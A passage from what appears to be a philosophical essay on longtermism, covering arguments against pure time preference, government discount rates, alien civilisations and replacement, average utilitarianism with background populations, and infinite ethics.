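### Why most philosophers reject it

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that a person's happiness is worth the same whenever they live, at least when judged "from the universal point of view". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes him, along with the economist Roy Harrod, who called pure time preference a polite expression for rapacity. Greaves admits that this is hardly an argument. People who share the intuition can't see how the value of curing a headache could depend on the year, but that gives other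 people no reason to agree.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that lateness alone doesn't reduce value, by comparing time with space. Nobody thinks that a death matters 1 percent less for every mile between us and the victim. On that formula, a drowning 10,000 miles away would count for about 10⁻⁴³ of a drowning beside us. The comparison isn't conclusive, since time differs from space in ways that might matter. For example, we can affect people who come later, but they can't affect us. But that difference concerns what people can do for each other, and a stranger on a remote island who will never do anything for us doesn't suffer any less for it.

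In their 1992 paper "Against the Social Discount Rate," Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit imagine a 21-year-old who learns that she must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a benefit or harm in Cleopatra's time counts more than 700 million times as much as the same one today, so by that reasoning Cleopatra would have been right to ask for the dessert. Most of us recognize this as a mistake when the discounted harm falls on people living now.

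Cowen has a more formal argument, which Greaves sets out. Suppose that Sarah, perhaps as a frozen embryo, could be born now or a century from now, and that the timing makes no difference to anyone else. Her life would have a welfare of 100 if she were born now and 110 if she were born later. The later life is better for her and worse for nobody, so it ought to be the better outcome. With δ at 1 percent, however, 110 a century from now has a present value of about 41, so the discounter has to call the later life the worse outcome. The discounter can accept this, but then needs to explain whom it is worse for. The argument does not count against someone who agrees that Sarah's later life would be the better outcome and claims only that we are permitted to care more about people now.

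If the discounting formula also applies to the past, a death in 1925 was 2.7 times as bad as a death today, which hardly anyone believes. A discounter can avoid this by giving full weight to everything up to the present and discounting only the future, but her judgments will then change as time passes. In Greaves's example, Ben discounts his future pleasure by 60 percent a day. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. The single doughnut is worth 0.4 to him and the pair 0.32, so he chooses the single one, and on Tuesday he still agrees with that choice. By Wednesday both days count in full, and he regrets his choice, although he has learned nothing new and could have predicted the regret on Monday.

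Greaves doesn't think this problem is decisive. Ben never tries to undo his decision while he still can, and people tolerate worse problems. But it seems odd in a theory of what is good. If Wednesday's doughnuts really were less valuable earlier, it is hard to see what raised their value.

Ramsey blamed a failure of imagination for our discounting of the future. Coleman and DeSteno's experiments fit this explanation fairly well, since the gap in empathy closed when participants vividly pictured the future suffering. This explains why people discount but doesn't prove them wrong, because vivid imagination might be what distorts our judgment.

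### The burden on the present

The best argument for pure time preference comes from the consequences of leaving it out, which Ramsey himself found. In his model, a nation saves to reach a maximum rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. Saving a pound less today lets people enjoy that pound now but slightly delays their approach to Bliss. He showed that the nation is saving the right amount when that amount, multiplied by the good that another pound of spending would do, equals the present shortfall from Bliss.

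In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Living on the other £200 gives it 3 units of enjoyment, 5 short of the maximum of 8. Spending an extra pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit, and multiplying that by the 300 pounds saved gives the shortfall of 5. Ramsey conceded that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

Kenneth Arrow later calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a zero rate would make us save over two thirds of our income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simple version in which invested wealth earns a constant return R and the best share of output to save is

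(R − δ) / (ηR)

With a return of 5 percent, Stern's values for δ and η imply saving 98 percent. The values William Cline used in 1992 (δ at zero and η at 1.5) imply 67 percent, and those Nordhaus used in 1994 (δ at 3 percent and η at 1) imply 40 percent. If δ is zero and η is 1, the present generation and every later one should save everything and consume nothing. Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, defended a positive rate in a 2017 paper on climate ethics, partly because he thinks that a rate of zero, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications. These savings figures make his objection hard to dismiss.

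The required saving rates depend on η as much as on δ, however. Raising η from 1 to 2 would cut Stern's saving rate from 98 to 49 percent without changing the weight given to later people. η reflects the view that poor people have a stronger claim to the next pound than rich people, and in this model we are the poor ones. Getting the same result by changing δ alone would require a δ of about 2.5 percent, at which a person born a century from now counts for 8 percent as much as a person today. Several economists therefore change η rather than δ, and others point out that faster technical progress would also reduce the saving required.

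A positive δ can also have terrible results. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1974 that in a simple economy that needs both machines and an exhaustible resource such as oil, the best plan under a positive δ lets consumption fall to zero in the long run. In the same year, Robert Solow found that consumption in such an economy could keep rising if the planner didn't discount. Tjalling Koopmans sensibly concluded that it is foolish to fix the rate before checking how it would affect each generation.

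Parfit thought discounting was the wrong way to limit the burden on each generation. If we believe that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should limit the sacrifice directly. A discount would excuse us even when helping takes almost no effort. Suppose a clerk could prevent a thousand deaths in the year 3026 by ticking a box. At 1 percent a year, those deaths count as a twentieth of a death today, so a small inconvenience to enough people in the office might outweigh them, even though nobody would be overburdened. Cowen and Parfit reply similarly to people who want to favour their own generation as they favour their families. They argue that future welfare can be just as valuable as ours without anybody having a duty to maximise the total.

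Defenders of discounting can answer, as Greaves explains, that their function is meant to rank options by how advisable they are once we have taken our permissions into account, not to measure impartial value. This is a coherent use of a discount rate, but a defender who uses it this way no longer claims that lateness itself reduces value, and instead takes the same position as the councillor who put his own city and century first.

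### Drawing a line

The councillor might prefer a cutoff to a percentage, counting everything in full for 1,000 years and nothing after that. Suppose a leak kills one woman on the last day that counts and another, who suffers just as much, the day after. Under the cutoff, preventing the first death is worth a great deal of money, but preventing the second, or even a million like it, is worth nothing.

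Laws have sharp cutoffs like this. A country may set its voting age at 18 because officials need a rule they can apply, even though people don't become wise overnight and any nearby age would have worked. A 1,000-year cutoff could be justified in the same way. But then value doesn't stop at the cutoff, and a million deaths just beyond it would be an excellent reason to make an exception.

The line must also either stay on one calendar date or move as the years pass. If it stays, people living a century before that date will care about only the next hundred years, and those living just after it will find that their own deaths don't matter. So it presumably moves, always 1,000 years ahead of whoever is deciding. Suppose the geologists expect the shallow site to leak in 1,000 years and a week. Today the leak counts for nothing, so the council saves money by burying the canister there. A week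 later the leak counts in full, and the council must pay to dig the canister up again, as everyone involved could have foreseen. This is worse than Ben's regret, because Ben never reversed a decision, while the council reverses one it could have got right for less money.

Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that successive generations will disagree if the discount rate varies with distance in time. If we used a higher rate for the first fifty years than for later ones, he wrote, we would compare enjoyments in 2000 with those in 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher rate. Only a constant rate avoids this disagreement. Anyone who wants lateness to reduce value, and wants her plans to stay consistent over time, must therefore discount at a constant compound rate. At 1 percent a year, this multiplies value 10,000 years from now by about 10⁻⁴³.

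According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who plans for T years also has to decide how much to leave behind at the end, in case the world continues, and can't do this without some view of the world after T. If she gives that world no weight, her best plan is to leave nothing. She would eat the whole last harvest without saving any seed and catch all the remaining fish in the final season. Real planners with a thirty-year horizon instead assign some value to the forests and factories still standing in year thirty, which are valuable mostly because of the people who will use them afterwards.

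### Futures without end

The remaining argument for discounting is about infinite totals, not how people feel about posterity. Suppose humanity goes on for ever. Total welfare is infinite whether every generation has a welfare of 1 or a welfare of 2, so adding up welfare can't show that the happier future is better.

The mathematician David Gale described a cake that never goes stale and that infinitely many generations must share. If one generation gets more than another, a more even division would do more good, because extra cake benefits people more when they have less. But the only perfectly even division gives every generation nothing, which is the worst outcome. Every division is therefore worse than some other unless later benefits are discounted, in which case the best division gives successive generations slices that shrink towards nothing.

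In the 1960s Koopmans and Peter Diamond asked what conditions any score for endless futures would have to meet. Two seem hard to reject. The score should go up if one generation does better and none does worse. Two futures that differ only slightly in how well each generation fares should have similar scores. Diamond published a proof, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, that no score can meet both conditions and also treat every generation equally.

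A simpler case helps show why. Suppose the generations alternate forever between a welfare of 0 and a welfare of 1, starting with 0. Raising the first generation to 1 and leaving the others alone clearly improves the future. Yet the new future still contains infinitely many 0s and 1s, so we could have got the same pattern by reordering the original generations. Anyone who thinks order makes no difference must therefore say that the two futures are equally good. Diamond's result is stronger because it requires only that swapping two generations makes no difference, though it then needs the condition about small differences to produce the conflict.

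The result applies only to futures with infinitely many generations, so it doesn't refute equal treatment in general. When the number is finite, even if it is 10⁴⁵, simple addition meets all the conditions and gives everybody the same weight. We can't rule out an endless future, and anyone who gives it any probability has a real problem, since the infinite totals will swamp the finite ones in their sums. But that problem comes from infinity, and it would remain even if every generation were happy, brief and entirely predictable.

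The proof also doesn't establish how much to discount, or when to begin. A score could give every generation equal weight for the next billion years and reduce the weights only after that. Koopmans got closer to a constant rate by adding further conditions. One is that if two futures begin the same way, deleting the shared beginning and moving everything else earlier shouldn't change how we rank them. This condition is attractive for the reason Ramsey gave about successive generations, but it can be disputed, and it permits a discount rate of one part in a trillion.

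Another option is to compare futures without giving each one a single score. Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing the running totals of two futures and preferring the one whose total eventually stays ahead. A future worth 2 in every generation then beats one worth 1 in every generation without any discount, and swapping two generations doesn't change the totals once both have lived. If the two totals keep overtaking each other forever, the method gives no ranking. These gaps seem easier to accept than the view that a child's pain is less bad because of when it happens, particularly since they appear only in comparisons nobody will ever face. Some people still find them intolerable in a theory of value.

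### What governments do

Governments have to choose discount rates while this dispute continues, and they justify their choices mostly on practical grounds. US federal agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations using Circular A-4, a document from the White House budget office. Its 2003 version sets rates of 3 and 7 percent, based on the returns on government bonds and private capital respectively. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a version that used 2 percent, and somewhat less for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to bring back the 2003 version. At 3 percent, $1 million of harm a century from now is worth about $52,000 today, and at 7 percent about $1,150.

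Greaves describes two arguments for taking discount rates from markets. The first is that if other investments earn 7 percent, money put into a project that earns less could do more for the same future people elsewhere. This is a good argument when somebody will actually invest the money and pass on the proceeds, but no fund has ever paid out after a thousand years. The second is that market rates are democratic, since they reflect how much people are willing to give up now for the sake of later. But people born in 2300 can't take part in today's markets. The 2003 circular concedes that comparisons between generations raise special ethical questions, and it lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate, as long as the rate is above zero. One reason it gives for keeping the rate positive is that later generations will probably be richer.

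A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises researchers for often presenting their choice of discount rate as a scientific finding when it is an ethical one. It also criticises the Trump administration for entirely dismissing estimates of the social cost of carbon (the damage from an extra ton of emissions).

The UK Treasury has been more open about how it arrives at its discount rate. The schedule it introduced in 2003, in its guide to public spending known as the Green Book, starts at 3.5 percent and falls in steps to 1 percent after 300 years. Of the initial 3.5 points, two are for growing wealth, one is for the risk of a catastrophe or upheaval that would wipe out a project's benefits, and half a point is for pure time preference. The Treasury uses a lower rate, starting at 1.5 percent, for effects on health and life, because it accepts that getting richer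 doesn't make people value their lives less. In 2008 it advised officials to also test projects with very long-lasting effects on later generations at rates that leave out the half point for pure time preference.

The reason given for lowering the discount rate in steps is uncertainty about the future, not a view about what later people deserve. If we don't know whether the right rate is high or low, we can average the weights that each possible rate gives to the future. After a few centuries the high rates give almost no weight, so the low rates largely determine the average. Under the schedule, £1 million in 300 years is worth about £1,400 today, compared with £33 at a constant 3.5 percent. But the rate never reaches zero, so the weights keep shrinking, and by the year 12,000 the schedule gives people no more weight than a constant 1 percent rate would.

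The closest parallel to the council's canister is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the United States planned to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency limited radiation doses to people nearby for 10,000 years, largely because it thought predictions beyond that were too uncertain to regulate by. Congress had told the agency to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, whose panel had seen no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The panel thought the highest doses might come much later and that the rock was stable enough to assess for about a million years. In 2004 a federal appeals court threw out the 10,000-year period because it departed from that advice. The court was enforcing a statute and didn't rule on what anyone owes to people that far in the future.

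The agency's 2008 rule covers the full million years, though the repository has never opened. It allows 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. An average American receives roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The agency again cited the growing uncertainty of its predictions, but the limit rises all at once even though uncertainty grows gradually. A family that received 90 millirem a year from its well would get six times the legal dose in year 10,000 and a legal dose the next year.

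## Whether the rest of the universe changes what our future is worth

If the rest of the universe is empty, its size gives no reason to discount our future. But other beings could make our future worth less. If humanity died out, another civilisation might settle the galaxies that our descendants would have used, so less would be lost. Each additional life might also add less value in a universe already full of them.

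Total utilitarians can ignore this comparison with sandwiches because they only add up welfare, but they still have to ask whether anyone would take our place.

### Are we alone?

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share that have planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the chances that life, intelligence and detectable technology develop there, and the number of years such a civilisation lasts. People usually put in one best guess for each factor and often get a large answer. The contrast between that answer and our failure to detect any other civilisation is known as the Fermi paradox.

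Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using single guesses for things we hardly know. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation at any star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its midpoint of 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. But if we draw all nine factors at random from their ranges, about 21 percent of draws give an empty galaxy. The average is still 100, because a few draws give thousands of civilisations.

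The real factors are much less certain than these. Estimates of how often life begins on a suitable planet differ by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the single guesses with ranges based on current science and found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Because nobody has seen any aliens, they raised these to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe, depending on how likely we would have been to notice them. In an FAQ about the paper, Sandberg stresses that they claim only that we could be alone.

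The exact percentages depend on how wide the ranges are, which is partly a matter of judgment, but the general point holds because a product of very uncertain factors will often be close to zero even when its average is large. "Alone" also has a narrow meaning here, because Drake's equation counts only civilisations that exist now and that we could detect. A galaxy without any might still be full of animals. These probabilities are therefore not enough to support Kahane's Solitary Significance Argument, which requires the rest of the universe to contain nothing of value.

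### Civilisations that expand

Hanson, Martin and colleagues think we probably have alien neighbours, though very distant ones (*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, 2021). They model "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only when they meet one another. In their model, no civilisation like ours can arise in space that a grabby one already holds.

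Their evidence is that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. Life on Earth may have had to pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet's lifetime. The chance of passing n hard steps within a time T is roughly proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so nearly all civilisations ought to appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon have filled the universe, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky, as we do, must have appeared before then.

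The model uses only three numbers. Hanson and colleagues estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as a typical starting date for one. They infer how fast these civilisations expand from the fact that we don't see any, because slow expanders would take up large, obvious patches of our sky, while very fast ones would reach us soon after their light did. The third number is how many hard steps there are, for which they use a middle value of six. On these figures, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

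The number of hard steps is difficult to estimate from one planet's history. If hard steps explain our timing, they should on average divide a planet's habitable period into equal parts. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear on Earth, which suggests 12.5 steps. Complex life has perhaps 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9 steps. If complex life could last 1.8 billion more years, Haqq-Misra and Wolf's maximum for plants, the same calculation would give about 2.4. Hanson and colleagues admit that we might not be early if there are fewer than three steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

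Other researchers have questioned different parts of the model. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that it is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that our part of the universe is much like any other, because if most regions are full and ours is empty, we live somewhere unusual. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a speculative paper, disputes that expansion would be easy to see. Astronomers have searched for galaxies that glow with the waste heat of enormous industries and found no obvious cases, but the search could have missed machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility. They predict that if aliens change the regions they occupy only subtly, astronomers might find the edges of alien territory as long arcs in the sky.

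S. Jay Olson built similar models before Hanson did. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), other expanding civilisations in Olson's models are on the order of a billion light years away. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) defends a deliberately simple model, because a critic can dismiss a complicated one by attacking any of its assumptions. Simplicity makes these models easier to check, but they are all based on one inhabited planet and an apparently empty sky.

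Hanson and colleagues point out that the galaxy many people imagine, full of civilisations that stay at home, would be bad news for anyone who hopes humanity will spread. If these quiet civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect even one other in our galaxy's history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 ever become "grabby" and expand through space. For us to expect one in the galaxy today, fewer than about one in ten million must do so. Our own chance would presumably be similar, so the longtermist scenarios with the most future people would be unlikely even if we survive the next century.

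### If others took our place

Suppose our descendants would create value S by settling some region of space. If they never get there, other beings will settle it with probability r, and will create q times as much value as we would have. On an impartial count, our extinction then costs

S(1 − rq)

in that region. The cost is S if the region would otherwise stay empty, and nothing if others are certain to settle it and do equally well.

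| How good their civilisation is compared with ours (q) | 50% chance they settle | 90% chance they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as good | 0 | −0.8S |
| Equally good | 0.5S | 0.1S |
| Half as good | 0.75S | 0.55S |
| Worthless | S | S |
| Bad on the whole (q = −0.5) | 1.25S | 1.45S |

In the top right cell, our extinction would make the future better. In the bottom row, our extinction would be worse than if nobody else existed, because our survival would keep a worse civilisation from taking over the region. The quality of other civilisations therefore matters as much as whether they exist, and is much harder to estimate. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, say that "all bets are off" about average welfare in advanced alien civilisations, which could be very high or very low. With so little evidence, it seems reasonable to guess that q is about 1 on average.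 Expecting humans to do unusually well may be a weak reason to reject that guess, since aliens may expect the same of themselves.

If humanity went extinct, another civilisation that took our place and did exactly as well would make up only for the lives lost after it arrived. On Hanson and colleagues' figures, nobody would reach us for at least 200 million years, so every life in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which covers only about a million years, would still be lost. In their scenario of a settled Solar System, which lasts ten billion years, a fiftieth of the future lives would be lost if such a civilisation took over after 200 million years, and a fifth if it took over after 2 billion.

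Replacement could therefore greatly reduce the largest estimates, but it can't easily reduce them to nothing. Suppose there is a 39 percent chance that no one else will ever settle our part of the universe. Even if any other settlers would replace us perfectly and immediately, the expected loss from extinction would still be 39 percent of what it would be in an otherwise empty universe. The 39 percent comes from the low end of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's range, which concerns civilisations that exist now, and the true chance may be lower because others could arise later. But it would have to be very low to change the result of a comparison that longtermists think favours their view by a factor of a million.

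The argument also applies only to extinction. A tyranny that survived and spread through space would keep other civilisations out, so the existence of good ones nearby wouldn't make up for it and might even make it worse. And people who care about the future because they love humanity, as Scheffler thinks many of us do, won't accept happy beings elsewhere in the galaxy as a replacement.

### The average view in a crowded universe

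Other beings can also affect the value of our future without any contact with us. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. It seems to avoid longtermist arguments based on the size of the future population, because a trillion people at a given level of welfare have the same average as a million.

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. We can raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create any number of new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are enough of them, but on the average view, helping the existing people is always better, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2.

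But the average has to include everybody. Tarsney and Thomas call the beings who will exist at the same levels of welfare whatever we choose the background population. Suppose there are N of them with average welfare b, and we can add m beings with welfare w. The average goes from b to (Nb + mw)/(N + m), so it changes by

m(w − b)/(N + m)

If the background population N is 10¹⁵, its average welfare b is 5 and the added people's welfare w is 6, adding ten billion people (10¹⁰) raises the overall average by about 0.00001, and adding ten trillion (10¹³) raises it by about 0.0099. The larger addition has a thousand times as many people and does about 990 times as much good. With a background population of only ten billion, the same additions would raise the average by 0.5 and 0.999, so the larger one would do only about twice as much good.

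The background makes this difference because N + m hardly varies when N is much larger than m, so the formula is close to m(w − b) divided by a fixed number. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks options by m(w − b). On that view, an extra life improves the world if its welfare is above a certain level, here b, and twice as many such lives are twice as good. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background grows, the average view comes to match critical-level utilitarianism, including on how much better one option is than another.

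Their own example turns out differently with a large background population. If we add 10¹⁵ beings with a welfare of 0 to the ten billion people, creating new people with a welfare of 1.5 becomes better than helping the existing people once there are about 6.7 billion new people.

### How many others there are

Even without aliens, the background population includes animals that lived on Earth in the past, whose lives we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Counting every vertebrate of the past 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰.

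Some people will object that a mouse should count for less than a person. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher who thinks that animals have lower moral status than people, suggests one fiftieth, which still leaves about 10¹⁶ mammals. Even if we weight every mammal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, and treat all of them as mice, about 10¹³ remain, a thousand times the number of people alive today.

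These numbers may still be small compared with our own future. Ten billion people at a time for a billion years would be about 10¹⁷ lives, and a civilisation spread across many galaxies could have vastly more. But if other civilisations like that exist, most are out of our reach, because our descendants could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies and the whole universe is at least 154 times larger than that. The background would then be far larger than our future, however well we do.

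Tarsney and Thomas work out what the average view implies about extinction. They assume ten billion people alive today with an average welfare of 1, a possible future population of 10¹⁷ with an average of 2, a background with an average of 0, and a 50 percent risk of a catastrophe that would prevent that future. Their results imply that everyone alive should be willing to give up 1 percent of their welfare for these reductions in the risk:

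| View | Background population | Reduction worth the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 1 in 200 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1 in 2 billion |
| Critical-level | Any | 1 in 2 billion |

So a universe full of other beings can make an average utilitarian care more about human extinction relative to present welfare, even though both affect the average less. People who say we are too small a part of the universe for our future to matter expect the opposite.

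Many views that value equality behave similarly. Tarsney and Thomas show that with a large background, most of those they examine agree with prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare but gives extra weight to the worse off. They found one exception, a view that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below. If the background consists of enough beings at a welfare level of 100, then on this view it is better to add two people at 99 than one at 98 and another at 1,000. The background doesn't preserve the ratios between benefits in this case, but few people would accept the view after seeing the example.

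### When other people's happiness counts against us

The background can also change whether our future is good or bad. In the example, the background's average welfare, b, was 5 and future people had a welfare of 6. If b were 7, adding ten trillion people with a welfare of 6 would lower the overall average by 0.0099. On the average view, their existence would then make things worse, even though they would be just as happy.

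We can only guess which case we are in. If the background population is mostly small wild animals, many of which die soon after birth, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. Almost any decent human future would improve on that. If the background population is mostly citizens of advanced civilisations, its average welfare might be much higher than anything we could achieve.

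Worse still, the average view can rank adding miserable people above adding happy ones. Suppose a vast background population has an average welfare of 5, and we must add either one person at −1, whose life is worse than no life at all, or ten people at 4. The one person is 6 below the average, while the ten are 10 below it in total. Adding the miserable person therefore lowers the average less, so the average view implies that we should add her. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, for any number of miserable lives, there is some number of good lives that would be worse to add, on the average view, given a suitable background population. They find this about as hard to accept as the problems of total utilitarianism that the average view was supposed to avoid.

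### A limit on value

A crowded universe seems to matter more if there is a limit to how good the universe can be. Suppose each extra 10¹⁵ happy lives closes half of the remaining gap between the world's value and its upper limit. In a universe with no happy lives, the first 10¹⁵ would take us halfway to the limit. If 10¹⁷ happy lives already exist, the gap has halved a hundred times, and another 10¹⁵ would add about 10³⁰ times less value than the first 10¹⁵ did. On this view, our whole future could be worth almost nothing, even if it went extremely well.

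But if the limit applies to everything good and bad, helping someone today is also worth 10³⁰ times less than it would be in an empty universe, so the ranking of our options doesn't change. The limit changes our priorities when it doesn't apply to everything we care about. For example, a person might think that the value of happy lives has a limit but the badness of suffering doesn't. In a universe already rich in happiness, she would have almost no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of more happy people, but as much reason as ever to prevent someone from being tortured, whether tomorrow or in a million years.

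She would also need to be nearly certain that the universe was rich in happiness. If she thought there was a 1 percent chance that hardly any happy lives existed elsewhere, future happy lives would still have about 1 percent of the value they would have in an empty universe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's results suggest that it would be a mistake to be nearly certain of this about the observable universe. The much larger universe beyond it is more likely to contain somebody, so this reply is weaker against a view that counts the whole universe.

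A weaker limit has less effect. On variable value views, extra people make the world better, but each adds less than the one before. One version multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with population size but eventually levels off. When the background population is huge, that number can hardly rise, so only the average makes a difference. Tarsney and Thomas show that these views also agree with the critical-level view in that case, so a future with a thousand times as many people at the same level of welfare is again about a thousand times as good or as bad.

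### Should distant beings affect our choices?

It seems absurd that what we ought to do should depend partly on the happiness of strangers we can never affect. Derek Parfit made a well-known objection of this kind to the average view. If the ancient Egyptians were very happy, having a child today is more likely to lower the average welfare of all lives ever lived, so a couple who wanted to do the right thing would have to study Egyptology. They would have even more reason to study the welfare of Cambrian fish and of beings in galaxies whose light will never reach us. A view that puts a limit on the value of happy lives faces the same objection, because the value of a new life would depend on how many happy lives there had been elsewhere.

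The total view avoids the objection, as does any view that assigns each life its own value and adds up the values. On these views, the background contributes the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This is a strong but not decisive reason to prefer such views, since someone may think that rarity matters, and that the last happy family in the universe is more precious than one of a trillion.

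She might instead keep the average view but apply it only to beings her choices could affect, meaning those in her causal future. This would exclude the Egyptians and the distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the attractive idea that we should make the world better, since an act could raise the average among beings in her causal future while lowering the average for the whole world.

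It also sets people who share the same values against each other. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, one person, here called Ann, must create either one person with a welfare of 0 who will live now, or one with a welfare of −1 who will live later. A second, here called Ben, will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, that person will be dead when Ben chooses, so he will leave them out of his average and create the one at 6. The average from Ann's position would be 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will have to include them, so he will create three people at 5 to raise the average. Ann's average would then be 3.5, so she chooses the worse life. Both would have preferred a person at 0 followed by three at 5 to this outcome, because the average would be 3.75 from Ann's position and 5 from Ben's.

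The restriction may also remove less of the background than it seems. Most of our choices hardly change how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century, even if they change which animals are born. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that these animals will include at least 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates. For a decision about bednets, most people alive in the coming decades are part of the background too. This reply is weaker for human extinction, which would change the whole human future and might change the future of other animals as well.

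### Infinite worlds

The universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many beings. Adding up welfare would then fail, as it does if humanity lasts forever, because neither saving a life nor killing ten billion people would change an infinite total. The average view also fails. If infinitely many beings have a welfare of 0 and infinitely many have a welfare of 10, their average can be anything between 0 and 10, depending on the order in which we count them.

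Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that we can often avoid this result by comparing only what differs between the options. If our actions affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we can reason as if that part were all there is. A doctor who cures a patient doesn't change distant galaxies, so the two outcomes differ only in the patient's health. A longtermist can compare a million good years on Earth with an early extinction in the same way. It is hard to see how a sensible theory could reject either comparison.

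It works only if what we can affect is finite. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* that it is, unless current physics is wrong in some fairly fundamental way. Nothing travels faster than light, so we can reach only a limited part of the universe. The physics of information also limits how much value the beings there could place on anything. This kind of limit restricts how much we can affect. Unlike the one in the sandwich comparison, it doesn't make an extra happy life within our reach less valuable because of happy lives elsewhere.

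A commenter on *The upper limit of value*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that our physics might well be wrong. He thinks there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that it is wrong in a way that allows infinite value, and 0.1 percent of infinity is still infinite. That probability is too high to dismiss. But if such a small chance of infinite value determines our decisions, it determines all of them, including how to treat a patient this afternoon. Even someone who ignored everything after next year would have to ask whether her choices today could have infinite value.

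So the objection can't support a cutoff for the far future in particular. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith (2022) accepts that infinities cause serious trouble for the theories behind longtermism, but thinks they are everyone's problem. He tentatively suggests helping our civilisation reach a wise and technologically mature future, in which people would understand the problem better and could do more about it.

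## Whether the far future is too unpredictable to count

One councillor voted for the cheap waste site only because she doubted that anybody could predict what would happen there in a million years. Her objection doesn't depend on any view about the value of distant lives. Wilkinson argues that rejecting longtermism regardless of the facts has severe theoretical drawbacks, and that disputing the facts is more promising. The strongest factual argument is that after some date we can't tell whether anything we do now will help or harm, so the expected effects of our actions beyond that date are close to zero.

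Ordinary uncertainty doesn't justify leaving the year one million out of her decision. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people will live above the shallow site when it leaks, a 50 percent chance that they will drink the groundwater, and a 50 percent chance that they will have no cure. If the leak would then kill 1,000 people, the shallow site would cause 25 deaths in expectation. Though very unsure, she still has a reason to prefer the deep site, because poison is much more likely to hurt people than to help them. To leave out the year one million, she has to show either that help and harm are equally likely or that her choice will almost certainly have stopped making a difference by then.

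In an early draft of his paper, Tarsney explains that longtermists have to predict something that they can change and that also matters. Anyone can predict that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but nobody can do much about it. Anyone can also change the distant future predictably by aiming a laser pointer at the sky. In a billion years, some of its light will be crossing a patch of space that would otherwise have been dark, but nothing good or bad will come of this.

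### The washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (*Utilitas*), Schwitzgebel (2025) gives three arguments that no one can be justified in expecting a present action to have more than a negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. In an earlier essay for the online magazine The Latecomer, he proposed discounting the welfare of people living then "all the way to zero". He bases the discount entirely on ignorance and accepts that what happens to those people matters.

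The first assumes that the universe may last forever. Raising your hand changes the paths of some particles, which change the paths of others without end, so any action may have infinitely many good and bad effects. This brings back the problem of infinite totals, so we can't use expected value to decide whether to give $100,000 for malaria drugs or burn the money to set fire to a neighbour's house. A longtermist could avoid this by counting effects only until the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy is left, because nobody can foresee anything after that. Schwitzgebel thinks this reply concedes a lot, since ignorance might then justify a much earlier cutoff. It might, but he still has to show that we are just as ignorant about what happens after the earlier date.

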